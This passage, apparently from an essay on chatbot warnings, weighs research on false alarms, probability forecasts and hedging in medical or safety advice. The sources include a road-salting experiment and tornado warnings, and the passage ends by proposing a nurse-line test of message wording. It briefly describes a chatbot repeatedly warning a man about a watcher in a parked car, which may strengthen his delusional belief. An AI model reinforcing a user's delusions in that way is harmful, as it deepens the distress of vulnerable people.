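False alarms can probably weaken people's response to later warnings, but they don't always, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested a remedy in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Their participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of a pretend budget, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $6,000, so the action threshold was a 1/6 (about 17%) chance of freezing. A computer advised them when to salt, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm.

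Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

That result is relevant to the dispute about chatbots. Telling people the honest probability didn't make them ignore the recommendation, which someone who wants to exaggerate for safety's sake might fear. If the forecast is "30% chance of freezing, so salt the roads", a warm night doesn't mean it failed, but the same night would make "salt the roads" alone look like a mistake.

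### What carries over to a private conversation

The two trials of care decisions apply most directly to chatbots, because their participants faced the same choice as someone asking a chatbot about a symptom. But their decisions were hypothetical, and a real patient also has pain and perhaps a bill to worry about.

The tornado research is harder to apply because chatbots could raise far more false alarms. About 99% of the alarms from the chatbot in the earlier example were false, compared with the three-quarters that Americans tolerate from tornado warnings. A user who had 60 conversations a year with that chatbot would get about six false alarms a year and one true alarm every 17 or 18 years. Nobody knows whether people would still go to hospital after the twentieth false alarm, and the survey of the Southeast isn't evidence that they would.

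People also have to find out that an alarm was false before they can learn to distrust the next one. They can find out when a tornado warning expires or a hospital sends them home, but a man whom a chatbot warns about a parked car may never learn who was in it. If the car leaves, he may think that the watcher has finished for the night. Repeated false alarms about a private threat like this could strengthen his belief, as seems to have happened with Hourican, instead of making him pay less attention. Research on public warnings doesn't show how often this happens, because everyone eventually sees when those alarms were false.

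The experiments on hedges apply best to a calm person reading a single answer, because their participants had nothing to fear from the questions and no history with the chatbot. "I'm not sure, but" would probably also make such a reader more careful about a stomach ache. The experiments don't show how the same words would affect someone in a delusional spiral.

Hedges can also help or harm, depending on whether the chatbot is right. If it mistakes a man's heart attack for indigestion, a hedge could save his life by sending him to a doctor, but if it correctly warns him of a heart attack, the same hedge could keep him at home. The experiments mixed right and wrong answers to factual medical questions, so they can't show how often either would happen in an emergency.

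Several of the views recommend giving an uncertain probability followed by a firm instruction, but none of the chatbot experiments tested that message. The road-salting game comes closest, but its players risked pretend money and had a threshold for acting of 17%, whereas a patient may need to act on 1%. A health service that runs its own chatbot and nurse line could test the message by telling half of the users with a worrying symptom "this may be an emergency, so ring the nurse now" and the other half "this is probably nothing, but ring the nurse now, because about 1 in 100 people with these symptoms need urgent treatment". Both groups would get safe advice, and the service could count how many in each group rang, and how many rang again the next time.
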